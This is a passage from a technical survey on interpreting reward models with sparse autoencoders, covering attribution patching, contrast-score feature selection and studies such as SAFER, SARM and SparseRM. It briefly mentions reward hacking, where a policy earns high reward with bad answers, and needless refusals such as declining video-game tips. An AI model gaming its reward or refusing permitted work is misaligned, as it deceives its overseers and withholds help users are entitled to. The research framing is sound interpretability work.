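The error term w · ε is easy to overlook. An SAE learns to keep the total error small across thousands of dimensions, of which the reward depends on only one direction. It can therefore reproduce the hidden state well and still lose much of the reward. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, deal with this by penalising errors along the reward direction separately. They infer a reward function from how RLHF changed a policy's answers, and then train an SAE on it with the loss

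‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (w · h − w · ĥ)²

where ĥ is the rebuilt hidden state. The second term is the squared error in the reward itself.

The formula holds only for an SAE applied to the final hidden state. At an earlier layer, w · d_i covers only the direct path from the feature to the head. Later layers may also use the feature and strengthen or reverse its influence, which w · d_i does not measure.

### The same split for the reward gap

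Subtracting the rejected response's sum from the chosen one's removes both constants:

Δ = Σ (w · d_i) · [ f_i(chosen) − f_i(rejected) ] + w · ( ε_chosen − ε_rejected )

A feature contributes to the gap only if its strength differs between the two responses. The following invented example has three features and no error.

| Feature | Alignment | Strength on chosen | Strength on rejected | Contribution to chosen reward | Contribution to rejected reward | Contribution to gap |
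|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent English | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Correct calculation | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Apology | −0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | | 7.4 | 5.9 | 1.5 |

Fluent English contributes 81% of the chosen response's reward, so it would top a list of features ranked by their contribution to that reward, but it contributes nothing to the preference over the rejected response. The apology feature lowers both rewards, but it widens the gap between them because the rejected response apologises more.

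Beigi and colleagues met the same problem when they looked for features behind reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards with bad answers. The features with a high average contribution on such answers were mostly ones that matter everywhere, such as helpfulness. They therefore subtract each feature's usual contribution, divide by its standard deviation, and flag the feature only if the result exceeds 2.

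The error term also matters more for the gap than for the reward. Suppose the SAE's error along the reward direction has a standard deviation of 0.5 and is independent between the two responses. The error in the gap then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71, which is a tenth of the chosen response's reward in the example but almost half of the gap. The smaller a model's gaps, the more accurate an SAE must be for its features to explain them.

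### Contribution, causal effect and correct ranking

A part's contribution is its term in a sum that the network has already computed. This may differ from the part's causal effect, which is how much altering the part changes the reward when all later layers are recomputed. For example, an early MLP might detect a wrong answer and write this information in a direction orthogonal to w, so that its own contribution is zero. If a later layer uses the information to lower the reward, the split attributes the whole reduction to that layer, although altering the early MLP would have prevented it.

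Apart from the effect of normalisation, the two quantities are equal only where only the head follows. An experiment in reward-lens illustrates this, perhaps unintentionally. For each of six concepts, such as agreement or verbosity, the library computes a direction from the difference in activations between texts with and without the concept, by default at the final layer. It then adds multiples of this direction to the hidden state of a reward model from the Skywork series and records the reward. For agreement, the reward rose linearly with a slope of 1.00, which Nadaf considers strong evidence that the model represents agreement as a linear direction.

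At the final layer, though, the algebra predicts a nearly straight line for any direction, meaningful or not. The slope should be the length of w times the cosine of the angle between w and the direction. The published slopes fit this closely, since dividing each by its cosine gives about 2.9 for all six concepts. The intervention therefore adds no evidence beyond the cosines. The cosines are hard to interpret because they are almost the same for confidence (0.26) and hedging (0.25), which are near opposites.

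Neither a contribution nor a causal effect involves the raters. To find out whether a part helps the model rank pairs correctly, one has to remove it and measure accuracy again. Suppose a reward model has a gap of 5 on 60 pairs, 0.2 on another 30 and −1 on the last 10, so its accuracy is 90%. The table shows three features, each active in one of these groups, on the assumption that removing a feature only subtracts its contribution.

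| Where the feature is active | Contribution to the gap there | Average contribution over all 100 pairs | Accuracy without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 pairs with a gap of 5 | 2.0 | 1.20 | 90% |
| 30 pairs with a gap of 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 60% |
| 10 pairs with a gap of −1 | −1.5 | −0.15 | 100% |

The feature with by far the largest average contribution makes no difference to accuracy, because other contributions are enough to rank the pairs it affects correctly. The feature that contributes 0.09 determines the ranking of 30 pairs. If a model has many small gaps, a minor feature can change which response scores higher in many pairs, so a list of the largest contributions is an especially poor guide to that model's accuracy. The same caution applies to scores that compare a feature's strength on chosen and rejected responses, which researchers often use to select features.

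### Attribution patching and where it fails

Activation patching measures causal effects directly, but it needs a separate run of the network for every part. With reward-lens, patching the 64 sublayers of an eight-billion-parameter model took about half an hour for a single pair. At that rate, 695 pairs would take two weeks. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. If a is a part's activity on one text and a + δ its activity on the other, then

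true effect = R(a + δ) − R(a) ≈ ∇R(a) · δ

Here R is the reward as a function of that part's activity, and the gradient ∇R(a) is its slope at the starting point. A single backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives the gradients for all parts. For a part that feeds directly into the head, the gradient is w and the estimate equals the difference between the part's two contributions. For earlier parts, the estimate also includes their influence through later layers, as long as those layers respond in proportion.

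Attribution patching's estimates often don't match the true effects of patching. Suppose the later layers turn an activity a into a reward of 4σ(a), which levels off near 4. If a is 4 on the chosen response and 0 on the rejected one, patching in the rejected value lowers the reward from 3.93 to 2.00, a true effect of −1.93. But the slope at a = 4 is only 0.07, so attribution patching predicts 0.07 × (−4), or −0.28. It misses most of the effect because it assumes the slope stays at 0.07 as a falls to 0.

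Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in real language models to this kind of curvature in the layers after the patched part. Earlier corrections had used the curvature at the part itself, which turned out to be nearly unrelated to the curvature that matters. Their own correction adds a second-order term:

effect ≈ ∇R(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the output with respect to the part's activity, and computing the correction term takes just one extra backward pass. In the example, the correction improves the estimate from −0.28 to −0.83. Splitting the patch into four equal steps and correcting each gives −1.92, almost exactly the true value.

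The size of the error depends heavily on the task. Zhang and Wang measured it on the five parts with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of all effects. In one task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". Attribution patching was off by 19.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, and a five-step correction reduced this to 3.5%. On a task of completing factual statements, the error was 53.2%, and the correction reduced it only to 48.7%.

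Such errors can hide an important part of a model. In the small model GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect in the Mary and John task. Attribution patching underestimated this effect more than fourfold and ranked the head 27th. The second-order correction raised it to 12th.

The estimates also tend to be worse when the patched part is larger. The typical error was 4% to 7% for single attention heads but more than 40% for the output of a whole MLP or the entire hidden state. For SAE features in GPT-2, the estimates had a correlation above 0.999 with the true effects. This makes sense, since changing one feature moves the activations only a little and the second-order error shrinks with the square of the distance. The result is encouraging for work on features, but none of these tests used a reward model. Preference pairs may also be harder,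 because two responses usually differ in many words, while the prompts in these tests differ in one or a few.

Averaging over many pairs will not necessarily make attribution patching more accurate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the method misjudges the same parts in the same direction on prompt after prompt. In a GPT-2 example, four parts accounted for 80% of the total error. Because the errors are regular, exact patching on a few prompts is enough to estimate and subtract them. For factual statements, this cut the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%. On a single prompt, the errors of different parts tend to share a sign, so the researchers measure a small sample of parts exactly and correct all the other estimates by the sample's median error. Combined with exact checks of the largest estimates, this correction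 lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using the same computing time for exact checks alone.

### What reward-lens found in two reward models

Nadaf applied contributions and exact patching to two reward models with 32 layers each, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM. Both separate good responses from bad ones well, correctly ranking 93.5% and 94.2% of the library's own curated test pairs, respectively. The main analysis used a different set of about 695 RewardBench pairs per model, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 95 for verbosity.

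This method is hard to apply to ArmoRM because the model has no single weight vector. ArmoRM scores 19 qualities, such as helpfulness, each with its own vector, and combines the scores using weights that depend on the prompt. The library uses the average of the 19 vectors, so the contributions it computes don't add up to the reward ArmoRM gives.

In the Skywork model, the running total reaches half of the final gap only about 90% of the way through the layers, whichever category the pair comes from. ArmoRM reaches that point earlier, at 64% to 78% of its depth on average, with much more variation between pairs. The largest individual contributions also come mostly from late layers. In both models, the last MLP is among the ten largest contributors on at least 192 of the 200 pairs in all three large categories. In the Skywork model, the MLP before it is in the top ten almost as often.

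If the same MLP ranks first for harmful requests, wrong calculations and unhelpful advice, we can learn little from its rank about what made a particular response better. It may be where the network converts the output of earlier layers into a form the head can use.

Nadaf then checked whether sublayers with large contributions also have large causal effects, using only the first pair in each of the three large categories. For each of the 64 sublayers, the library patched activity from the rejected response into the chosen one. The table shows the rank correlation between the size of a sublayer's contribution and the size of its effect.

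| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork model's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first layer's MLP had the largest effect (30.31). Nadaf concludes that contributions do not predict causal importance and attributes this to redundancy. On this account, parallel paths compensate for the loss of a late MLP, but the network can't recover from damage to an early layer.

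But redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP. Only the normalisation and the head come after it, so no later layer could compensate. Changing its output at the final token should change the reward by about the difference between its contributions to the two responses.

A more likely reason is how the library aligns responses of different lengths. It copies activity from the rejected response into the chosen one, position by position, until the shorter one ends. If the rejected response is shorter, the final token of the chosen response keeps its own activity. The last MLP's output at earlier tokens can't reach the head, so the MLP's measured effect is zero no matter how much it contributes.

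The very large effects of early layers are also doubtful. Replacing the entire chosen response with the rejected one would change the reward by exactly the gap, which averages 6.4 on helpfulness pairs. An effect of 30 probably means the patch put the network in a state that neither response would produce. The first MLP's output depends mostly on the word at each position, and the patch combined the words of one response with the MLP's output for the other. The library has a check for such abnormal states, but the published comparison doesn't use it.

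A more basic mismatch is that contributions cover only the final token, while patching changes every position that the two responses share. Early layers mainly process the words of the response at their own positions, and attention later carries the results to the final token. Early layers would therefore tend to have small contributions and large patching effects even in a network with no redundancy.

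The correlations show that one of the library's two measurements can't replace the other. They are weak evidence about reward models in general because they come from six comparisons, and the two models' high accuracy doesn't make the test more reliable. A fairer test would patch only the final token on many pairs.

### Building a reward from features

Nadaf proposes splitting a reward into SAE features but has not yet done it. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to connect features with human feedback. They studied small language models after training on feedback, not the reward models themselves. They passed activations from five layers through SAEs and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recover the feedback from the result. The probes distinguished positive from negative feedback with at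 least 99.8% accuracy. But when the reward depended on a separate score for each word, the predicted and true scores were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of 0.02 to 0.09. Marks and colleagues note that the method does not explain mechanistically how the features affect the feedback.

A more direct approach is to design the reward model so that its reward is a sum of features from the start. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call their version SARM. They build it in two stages:

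1. They train an SAE on the activations halfway up a Llama model, using ordinary web text and only the last token of each sentence. It keeps the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama, that means 192 active features out of 65,536.
2. They discard all layers above that point and attach a linear head to the feature strengths. Then they freeze the SAE's encoder and train the head and the lower layers on 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

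The reward is then r = Σ z_i w_i, where z_i is the strength of feature i at the final token and w_i is its weight in the head. The sum has no error term because the head takes the features as input, so the activations don't have to be reconstructed from them. By contrast, *SteerRM* (2026) leaves existing reward models as they are and suppresses their formatting-related features.

SARM's largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scores 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork reward model built on the full eight-billion-parameter Llama. A reward model can evidently be made readable in this way without becoming less accurate.

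To test whether the trained features matter, Zhang and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size.

| Encoder | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the last token of sentences | 73.6 | 68.5 | 42.5 | 63.9 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 79.6 |
| Trained on all tokens | 71.5 | 68.0 | 40.6 | 62.3 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
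| Random | 68.4 | 65.7 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 64.9 |

The drop from 73.6 to 68.4 shows that a trained encoder is a better basis for a reward than a random one. They take it as proof that SARM uses the structured, interpretable features that the SAE found, but the trained encoder would also do better if it merely preserved more of the information in the activations, whether or not any single feature corresponded to a concept. Almost three quarters of the benefit comes from Focus and Ties, and the random encoder is slightly better at mathematics.

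Training adjusts the layers below the encoder, so these layers can learn to send useful signals through whatever features they are given, even random ones, as the score of 68.4 suggests. The same can happen with the SAE's features, so a feature that responded to one concept in web text may respond to something else once the layers below it have changed.

Zhang and colleagues therefore label the features after training. They collect passages from RM-Bench that activate each feature and ask GPT-4o to describe what the passages have in common. Some labels look sensible, such as "Harmful actions and advice" for a feature that activates on offers of stolen credit card data and has a negative weight. Others are less convincing. One of the three sample passages for "Ethical considerations", a feature with a positive weight, is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The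 samples for "Calculations and programming" include two boxed final answers and a sentence about reusable code that also appears under "General advice".

Because SARM uses only the final token, some of these features may represent surface cues at the end of a response, such as a stock closing phrase or a boxed answer, more than its content. One could test this by adding the same closing phrase to ethical and unethical answers and checking whether the feature still distinguishes them.

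Readable labels are weak evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values scored about as well on interpretability as ordinary SAEs. Even with a random, frozen encoder, about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on an automatic test of how well their descriptions fit. Labels also depend on which texts the describer sees. In an earlier report, Marks and colleagues sampled activations from film reviews, and 13 of the 50 features they examined in a model without feedback training got descriptions about opinions on films.

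The strongest evidence for SARM's features comes from changing a weight. Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most associated with safe responses, multiplied its weight by a constant and rescored RewardBench 2. The rewards of chosen responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of all other rewards barely changed. Under the formula, a response's reward must change by z_i times the change in w_i, so this result shows that the feature is active mainly on chosen safety responses.

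This still doesn't show that the model became better at preferring safe responses. The comparison group includes the rejected responses to the same safety prompts, along with every response to every other kind of prompt. Even a substantial rise in the rewards of the rejected safety responses could be hard to see in such a large group, and it would reduce the gain in the gap between preferred and rejected responses. Reporting the change in the gap for each safety pair, along with the accuracy before and after, would show whether the model improved.

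## Finding features by comparing chosen and rejected responses

An SAE produces thousands of features but doesn't show which ones affect the reward. A common shortcut is to run the model on many preference pairs and pick the features that are much more active on chosen responses than on rejected ones, or the reverse. This takes little compute and tends to find features with sensible descriptions. But the comparison relies on the raters' labels, so it can pick out features that the reward model doesn't use.

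### How SAFER selects safety features

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to safety. They trained reward models with one billion and three billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, two datasets built around harmful requests. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on activations from three quarters of the way through the reward model, first on web text and then on the last token of each sentence in the preference data.

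For each feature i, they add up its strength over all chosen responses (h_i⁺) and over all rejected responses (h_i⁻). The contrast score is

s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. Without C, a feature that was active on one chosen response and nothing else would get the maximum score of 1. If C is 1,000 and that feature's total strength is 5, it scores only 0.005, while a feature with totals of 3,000 and 1,000 scores 0.4.

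GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues kept 32 features with the top rating. On 500 random features, GPT-4o and human raters gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points.

Most of the feature descriptions look as expected. A feature for refusing to give illegal guidance is more active on chosen responses, and one for cybercrime is more active on rejected ones. But a feature for text about avoiding violence and harm is also more active on rejected responses. This may not be a mistake, because the raters also rejected needless refusals, such as a refusal to give tips for the video game *Dark Souls*. The sign of a contrast score reflects which responses raters chose in this dataset, and they did not always choose the one that sounds safer.

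The score also depends on length, because it adds up a feature's strength across sentences instead of averaging it. If chosen responses had 50% more sentences than rejected ones, a feature that was equally strong in every sentence would score up to 0.2.

### What the removal test shows

Shi and colleagues tested the 32 features by using them to look for bad training pairs. They scored each response by adding the strengths of the features associated with chosen responses, subtracting the strengths of those associated with rejected ones, and dividing by the response's length. A pair's score is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. They removed the lowest-scoring 2% to 10% of pairs and trained new reward models on the rest. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's safety section, averaged over the five amounts removed.

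| Pairs removed | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| At random | 92.3% | 94.5% |
| By the original model's reward gap | 92.6% | 94.7% |
| By the safety features | 93.5% | 95.8% |

The gain is only about one point. Accuracy after random removal ranged from 91.2% to 93.0% for the smaller model, so any single gain of that size could be noise from retraining. But removal by safety features did better than both alternatives for both models and all five amounts removed, which is unlikely to be luck. By contrast, reversing the labels of high-scoring pairs reduced accuracy on safety much more than on chat.

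Some low-scoring pairs look mislabelled. In one, the chosen response explains how to use someone's personal information without getting caught, and the rejected response advises against it. Another low-scoring pair is labelled correctly. The user asks how to "poison the atmosphere in a story", the chosen response gives writing tips, and the rejected one refuses to help with poisoning. Removing pairs like this takes away useful examples of needless refusals.

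The removal test shows that the features contain information about which pairs have trustworthy labels. It doesn't show that the original reward model uses them, because the test only used them to filter training data for new models. Shi and colleagues tested this more directly in a small additional experiment, where they multiplied the strength of one safety feature by five while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. The average reward of the chosen responses rose by 1.04 on the safety pairs and 0.02 on the chat pairs, so this feature affects the reward. Multiplying by five adds four times the feature's usual strength, so if the effect is linear, the feature normally adds about 0.26 to the reward of a chosen safety response. They report the effect on a rejected response for only one pair, and that response's reward didn't change.

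### A high contrast score with no effect on the reward

The contrast score compares chosen responses with rejected ones and doesn't use the reward. The following invented example has 1,000 pairs. The SAE is on the final hidden state, so each feature's contribution to the reward is its strength times its alignment with the reward direction. C is 200 because most other features are rarely active.

| Feature | Total strength on chosen | Total strength on rejected | Contrast score | Alignment | Contribution to the average gap |
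|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing offer of more help | 900 | 100 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct facts | 600 | 400 | 0.17 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Bold text | 500 | 500 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The closing-offer feature has a higher contrast score than any feature in SAFER, where the top score was 0.59. But deleting it would not change any reward, because the reward head does not use its direction. The network represents closing offers because it started as a language model, and raters' choices happen to correlate with them.

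Searching by contrast score can also lead to the opposite error, missing a feature that could decide many rankings. Suppose exactly one response in each pair uses bold text, with a strength of 1, and it is the chosen one half the time. The search would never find the bold-text feature, even though it widens the gap by 2 in half the pairs and narrows it by 2 in the others.

An alignment of exactly zero is an extreme case. Training pushes the network to use any feature that predicts the raters' choices, so a feature with a high contrast on the training pairs will often have some effect on the reward. The effect can still be tiny if another feature carries the same information, or if the pairs being compared differ from those the model was trained on.

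Real networks also show this difference between detecting something and acting on it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured how closely features in two Gemma 2 language models follow the input and how much amplifying them changes the output. Few features scored high on both. One feature was strongly active on the word "primary", but amplifying it moderately did not make the model write about anything primary. Dropping features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

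Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested the ranking of features by contrast. They kept the top 50 features, replaced the next 50 with random picks from ranks 51 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of these partly random sets steered the model better than the top 100 did.

For reward models, the best evidence comes from *SteerRM*, which looks for formatting features by comparing 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. *SteerRM* selected ten features using a Skywork reward model and then removed them from other reward models built on the same Llama model. On RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, removing the features raised accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% for one model but only from 51.0% to 52.3% for another. The features detect formatting,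 but how much they affect the reward depends on the model.

### Why contrasts tend to pick out surface cues

A selected feature that affects the reward may still represent something simpler than its description suggests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason. A stock word such as "wait" can have a single direction in the activations, while a complex property such as sound reasoning takes many forms and may be spread over many directions, with a small value in each. The SAE's penalty on feature strengths removes small values, so it removes much more of the complex property.

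Suppose a cue has strength 1 along one direction, and a complex property of the same total size is spread randomly over 100 others, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. If the penalty lowers every strength by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero, the cue's strength falls to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared size, while the complex property keeps about 1%. Comparing reasoning with other text would then mostly find the cue, even though the cue and the complex property differ equally between the two kinds of text.

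Ma and colleagues also tested this on language models. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best distinguished worked reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. They used another language model to examine 248 of the remaining features. It wrote text that activated a feature without containing any reasoning, and it reworded reasoning so that the feature stayed inactive. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

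These tests are strict. The 45% to 90% includes features that responded only weakly to the best of several ways of inserting words, and few features of any kind would pass ten rounds of deliberate searching for counterexamples. Reasoning could still be represented by many features together, but the results show that a large contrast is weak evidence for what a single feature means. "Safety" or "helpfulness" is probably as hard to identify as "reasoning".

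### SparseRM: a reward model built from contrast features

Selected features can also serve as the input to a new reward model. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) take an ordinary language model and use an existing SAE to count how often each feature is active at the last token of chosen and rejected responses. They keep the 128 features most strongly associated with chosen responses and the 128 most strongly associated with rejected ones. For each response, they take the dot product of the hidden state with each of these 256 features' directions and pass the results to a small neural network, the only part they train, which outputs the reward.

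With Gemma-2-9B and about 1,000 training pairs per task, SparseRM was 94.4% accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF, 90.2% on Red-Teaming, a set of attempts to provoke harmful answers, and 93.6% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Liu and colleagues compared it with four other reward models trained on the same data, including two ordinary ones that output a single number. SparseRM was the most accurate on TruthfulQA and beat most of the others on the two safety tasks, with less than 1% of their trainable parameters. The comparison covers only small training sets, which favour a method with few trainable parameters.

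The paper's own controls show how much of this accuracy depends on the selected features:

| Input to the small network | PKU-SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Strengths of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

Random directions are only 1.4 to 2.9 points less accurate than the selected ones, so most of SparseRM's accuracy comes from information available almost anywhere in the hidden state. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the chosen features represent preferences.

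When Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter training data for a policy, the policies scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher if the reward model used the selected features instead of the whole hidden state. They attribute this to greater robustness on unfamiliar text, but they report the best of five rounds of training for each policy, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Some of the data contain obvious surface cues. The paper includes example pairs that were used to prompt a language model to write more. In all three Red-Teaming examples with harmful or provocative questions, the better answer is longer. In one of them, the better answer is a long refusal that begins "As an AI language model", and the worse answer is "You can't do that." On TruthfulQA, the top ten features include one for negation or disagreement. This feature could reflect a judgment that a statement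 is false, but it could also reflect only the wording, since truthful answers to questions based on misconceptions often contain a denial.

### The solution-completeness study

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found that their own contrast between good and bad reasoning mostly reflected such cues. They took solutions that a language model had written during reinforcement learning, with rewards between −1 and 3. They labelled 1,000 with rewards of at least 2 as good reasoning and 1,000 with rewards of at most 0.5 as bad reasoning. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations on these solutions.

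They measured how well the features separate the groups using the silhouette, which compares each solution's distance to others in its own group with its distance to the other group. It is near 0 if the groups overlap and near 1 if they are far apart. With all 16,384 features, it was 0.005. They then kept only the features that each separated the groups on their own, and mapped the solutions with UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. On this map, the silhouette was 0.79.

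| Basis for telling good from bad solutions | Silhouette | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All features of their SAE | 0.005 | |
| Selected features, after UMAP | 0.79 | |
| All features of a general-purpose SAE | 0.012 | |
| Its 50 most different features, after UMAP | 0.02 | |
| Text classifier using words and short phrases | | 0.75–0.83 |
| Length, finished reasoning section and boxed answer | | 0.70 |
| Length alone | | 0.60 |

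The text classifier doesn't use the network's activations, yet it separates good solutions from bad ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on a separate held-out set. The median good solution has 1,211 words, and the median bad one has 453. A boxed final answer appears in 99% of good solutions and 69% of bad ones, so checking for one gives an AUC of 0.65 by itself. All good solutions finish their reasoning section, compared with 83% of bad ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the contrast mostly reflects whether a solution is complete, not the quality of its reasoning.

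The evidence that text alone can separate the groups is stronger than the evidence that completeness is the main reason. The AUC of 0.70 for the three structural cues has a standard deviation of 0.20, and the classifier still scored 0.83 after digits and answer-related words were removed from the text. Other differences, such as the topics of the problems, may also help it. Completeness could also be a cause of the reward, since a program has to find an answer before it can mark it correct. In that case, the features would help explain the reward without measuring reasoning.

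The general-purpose SAE was trained on ordinary text that wasn't selected by reward. None of its features passed the selection threshold, so the 0.79 depended on training an SAE on these particular solutions. The general-purpose features may still contain the information, because the silhouette is based on distances over thousands of features and a few useful ones can have little effect on it. A classifier trained on these features and tested on new solutions would be a fairer comparison with the text classifier.

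### Selecting features and testing them on the same data

Nagilla and colleagues point out another problem with the jump from 0.005 to 0.79. They selected features for how well they separated the two groups, then reported how well those features separated the same groups. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this circular analysis, or "double dipping", which can produce impressive results from pure noise.

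Suppose none of 16,384 independent features has anything to do with the labels. With 1,000 texts in each group, every feature's average will still differ slightly between the groups by chance. The 50 features with the largest differences will differ by about 0.145 standard deviations each. Adding them up, with the sign that favours the first group, gives a score with a difference of

50 × 0.145 / √50 ≈ 1.03 standard deviations

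and an AUC of about 0.77. On new texts, the same score has an AUC of 0.50. With only 100 texts in each group, the chance differences are about three times larger, and the AUC on the original texts is 0.99.

SAFER's removal test avoids this problem because it measures accuracy on RewardBench, which was not used to select the features. SparseRM's accuracies also come from held-out pairs. The circularity affects any study that presents the contrast scores of its top features, or a map of the selected features, as evidence of separation.

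### Controls for contrast methods

The simplest remedy is to select features on one half of the pairs and measure their contrast on the other half. All pairs from the same prompt should go in the same half, or the features may show a contrast in the second half because they respond to the prompt. If the SAE was trained on the preference data, that training should also use only the first half.

Shuffling the labels shows how large a contrast can arise by chance. For preference pairs, this means swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs and repeating the whole feature selection. If the highest contrast score is 0.59 with the real labels and stays below 0.1 in 199 shuffles, the probability of such a result by chance is at most 1 in 200. A surface cue that correlates with the labels will still pass both this test and the held-out test.

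A text-only classifier, trained and tested on the same split, provides a baseline. If it is as accurate as the selected features, the contrast between chosen and rejected responses gives no reason by itself to think the features represent more than cues in the text, although equal accuracy doesn't prove that cues are all they represent. Pairs that differ in only one respect, like those in *SteerRM*, make it much clearer what a feature responds to.

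Training a reward-blind SAE on similar text that was not selected by reward tests whether the features depend on the curated data. Nagilla and colleagues say their general-purpose SAE is only a partial test, because its training text differs from that of the one they trained on curated data in both kind and selection by reward. An SAE with random parts is another useful check. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs with frozen random parts scored 0.69 on a test of how well single features predict known concepts, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. A feature that predicts a label is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found a unit the network uses.

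Only an intervention shows whether the reward depends on the selected features. *SteerRM* removed its ten formatting features from each of six reward models and tested the models on RM-Bench. Average accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard comparisons, fell by 5.1 on Easy ones, and changed by about one point when the styles matched. We would expect this pattern if the features affect the reward through style and have little to do with correctness.

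Such an ablation needs controls. Replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction changes the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 on average in the layers that *SteerRM* uses, even if no feature is removed. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) handles this by running the model three times: with the SAE in place and all features intact, with the selected features set to zero, and with an equal number of random features set to zero. It also specifies in advance which results would count against the hypothesis. For a reward model, the random features should be about as active as the selected ones, since removing rarely active features would have little effect anyway.

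The result of removing a feature should include the change in pairwise accuracy as well as the change in the reward gap. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), removing a feature representing a particular name from the language model GPT-2 lowered the right answer's score margin by an average of 0.67 when that name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. Yet with fifteen such features removed together, the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly.

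## A case study: features of a preference model that separates poorly

*Interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders* (Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann, 2024) selects features by how much they affect the reward rather than how much they differ between chosen and rejected responses. It found features that clearly change the reward, but readers wondered why so many seemed superficial. Riggs replied that the preference model itself was poor.

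### How the study found its features

Riggs had tried the idea at a hackathon in October 2023. For *Sparse Autoencoders Find Features in Reward Models*, Wright and Riggs (credited as Smith) trained an SAE on layer 10 of a reward model based on the language model Pythia-6.9B. They removed the features one at a time and ranked them by how much the reward changed. The features with the largest effects mostly lowered the reward, and some seemed to respond to politics, fighting or pregnancy, though the two had looked only briefly at the texts. They suggested testing whether an answer to a question about pregnancy would score higher if the same content were written in euphemisms rather than plain terms.

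The 2024 study used a preference model trained on HH-RLHF. Riggs calls it GPT-J but gives its size as 6.9 billion parameters, which matches Pythia-6.9B. Riggs's Hugging Face account lists SAEs for reward models built on each, so it is unclear which one the study used. Brinkmann trained SAEs on the hidden state at layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20, using 125 million tokens of web text and HH-RLHF conversations. Each SAE has about 32,000 features.

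Riggs scored about 155,000 HH-RLHF pairs with the model and kept the 2,000 with the largest difference between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards. Removing all 32,000 features one at a time would have taken too long, so Riggs used attribution patching to pick the 300 most important and removed only those, one at a time, to measure their actual effects. This took about a hundredth of the compute.

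The attribution patching used integrated gradients with four steps, which average the slope of the reward at four points as a feature's strength falls to zero. In the earlier example, where plain attribution patching estimated a fall of 0.28 instead of the true 1.93, averaging the slopes at strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would give an estimate of 1.46. The later ablations correct overestimates among the 300 selected features, but they can't recover an important feature whose estimate was too low for it to be selected.

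### What the features respond to

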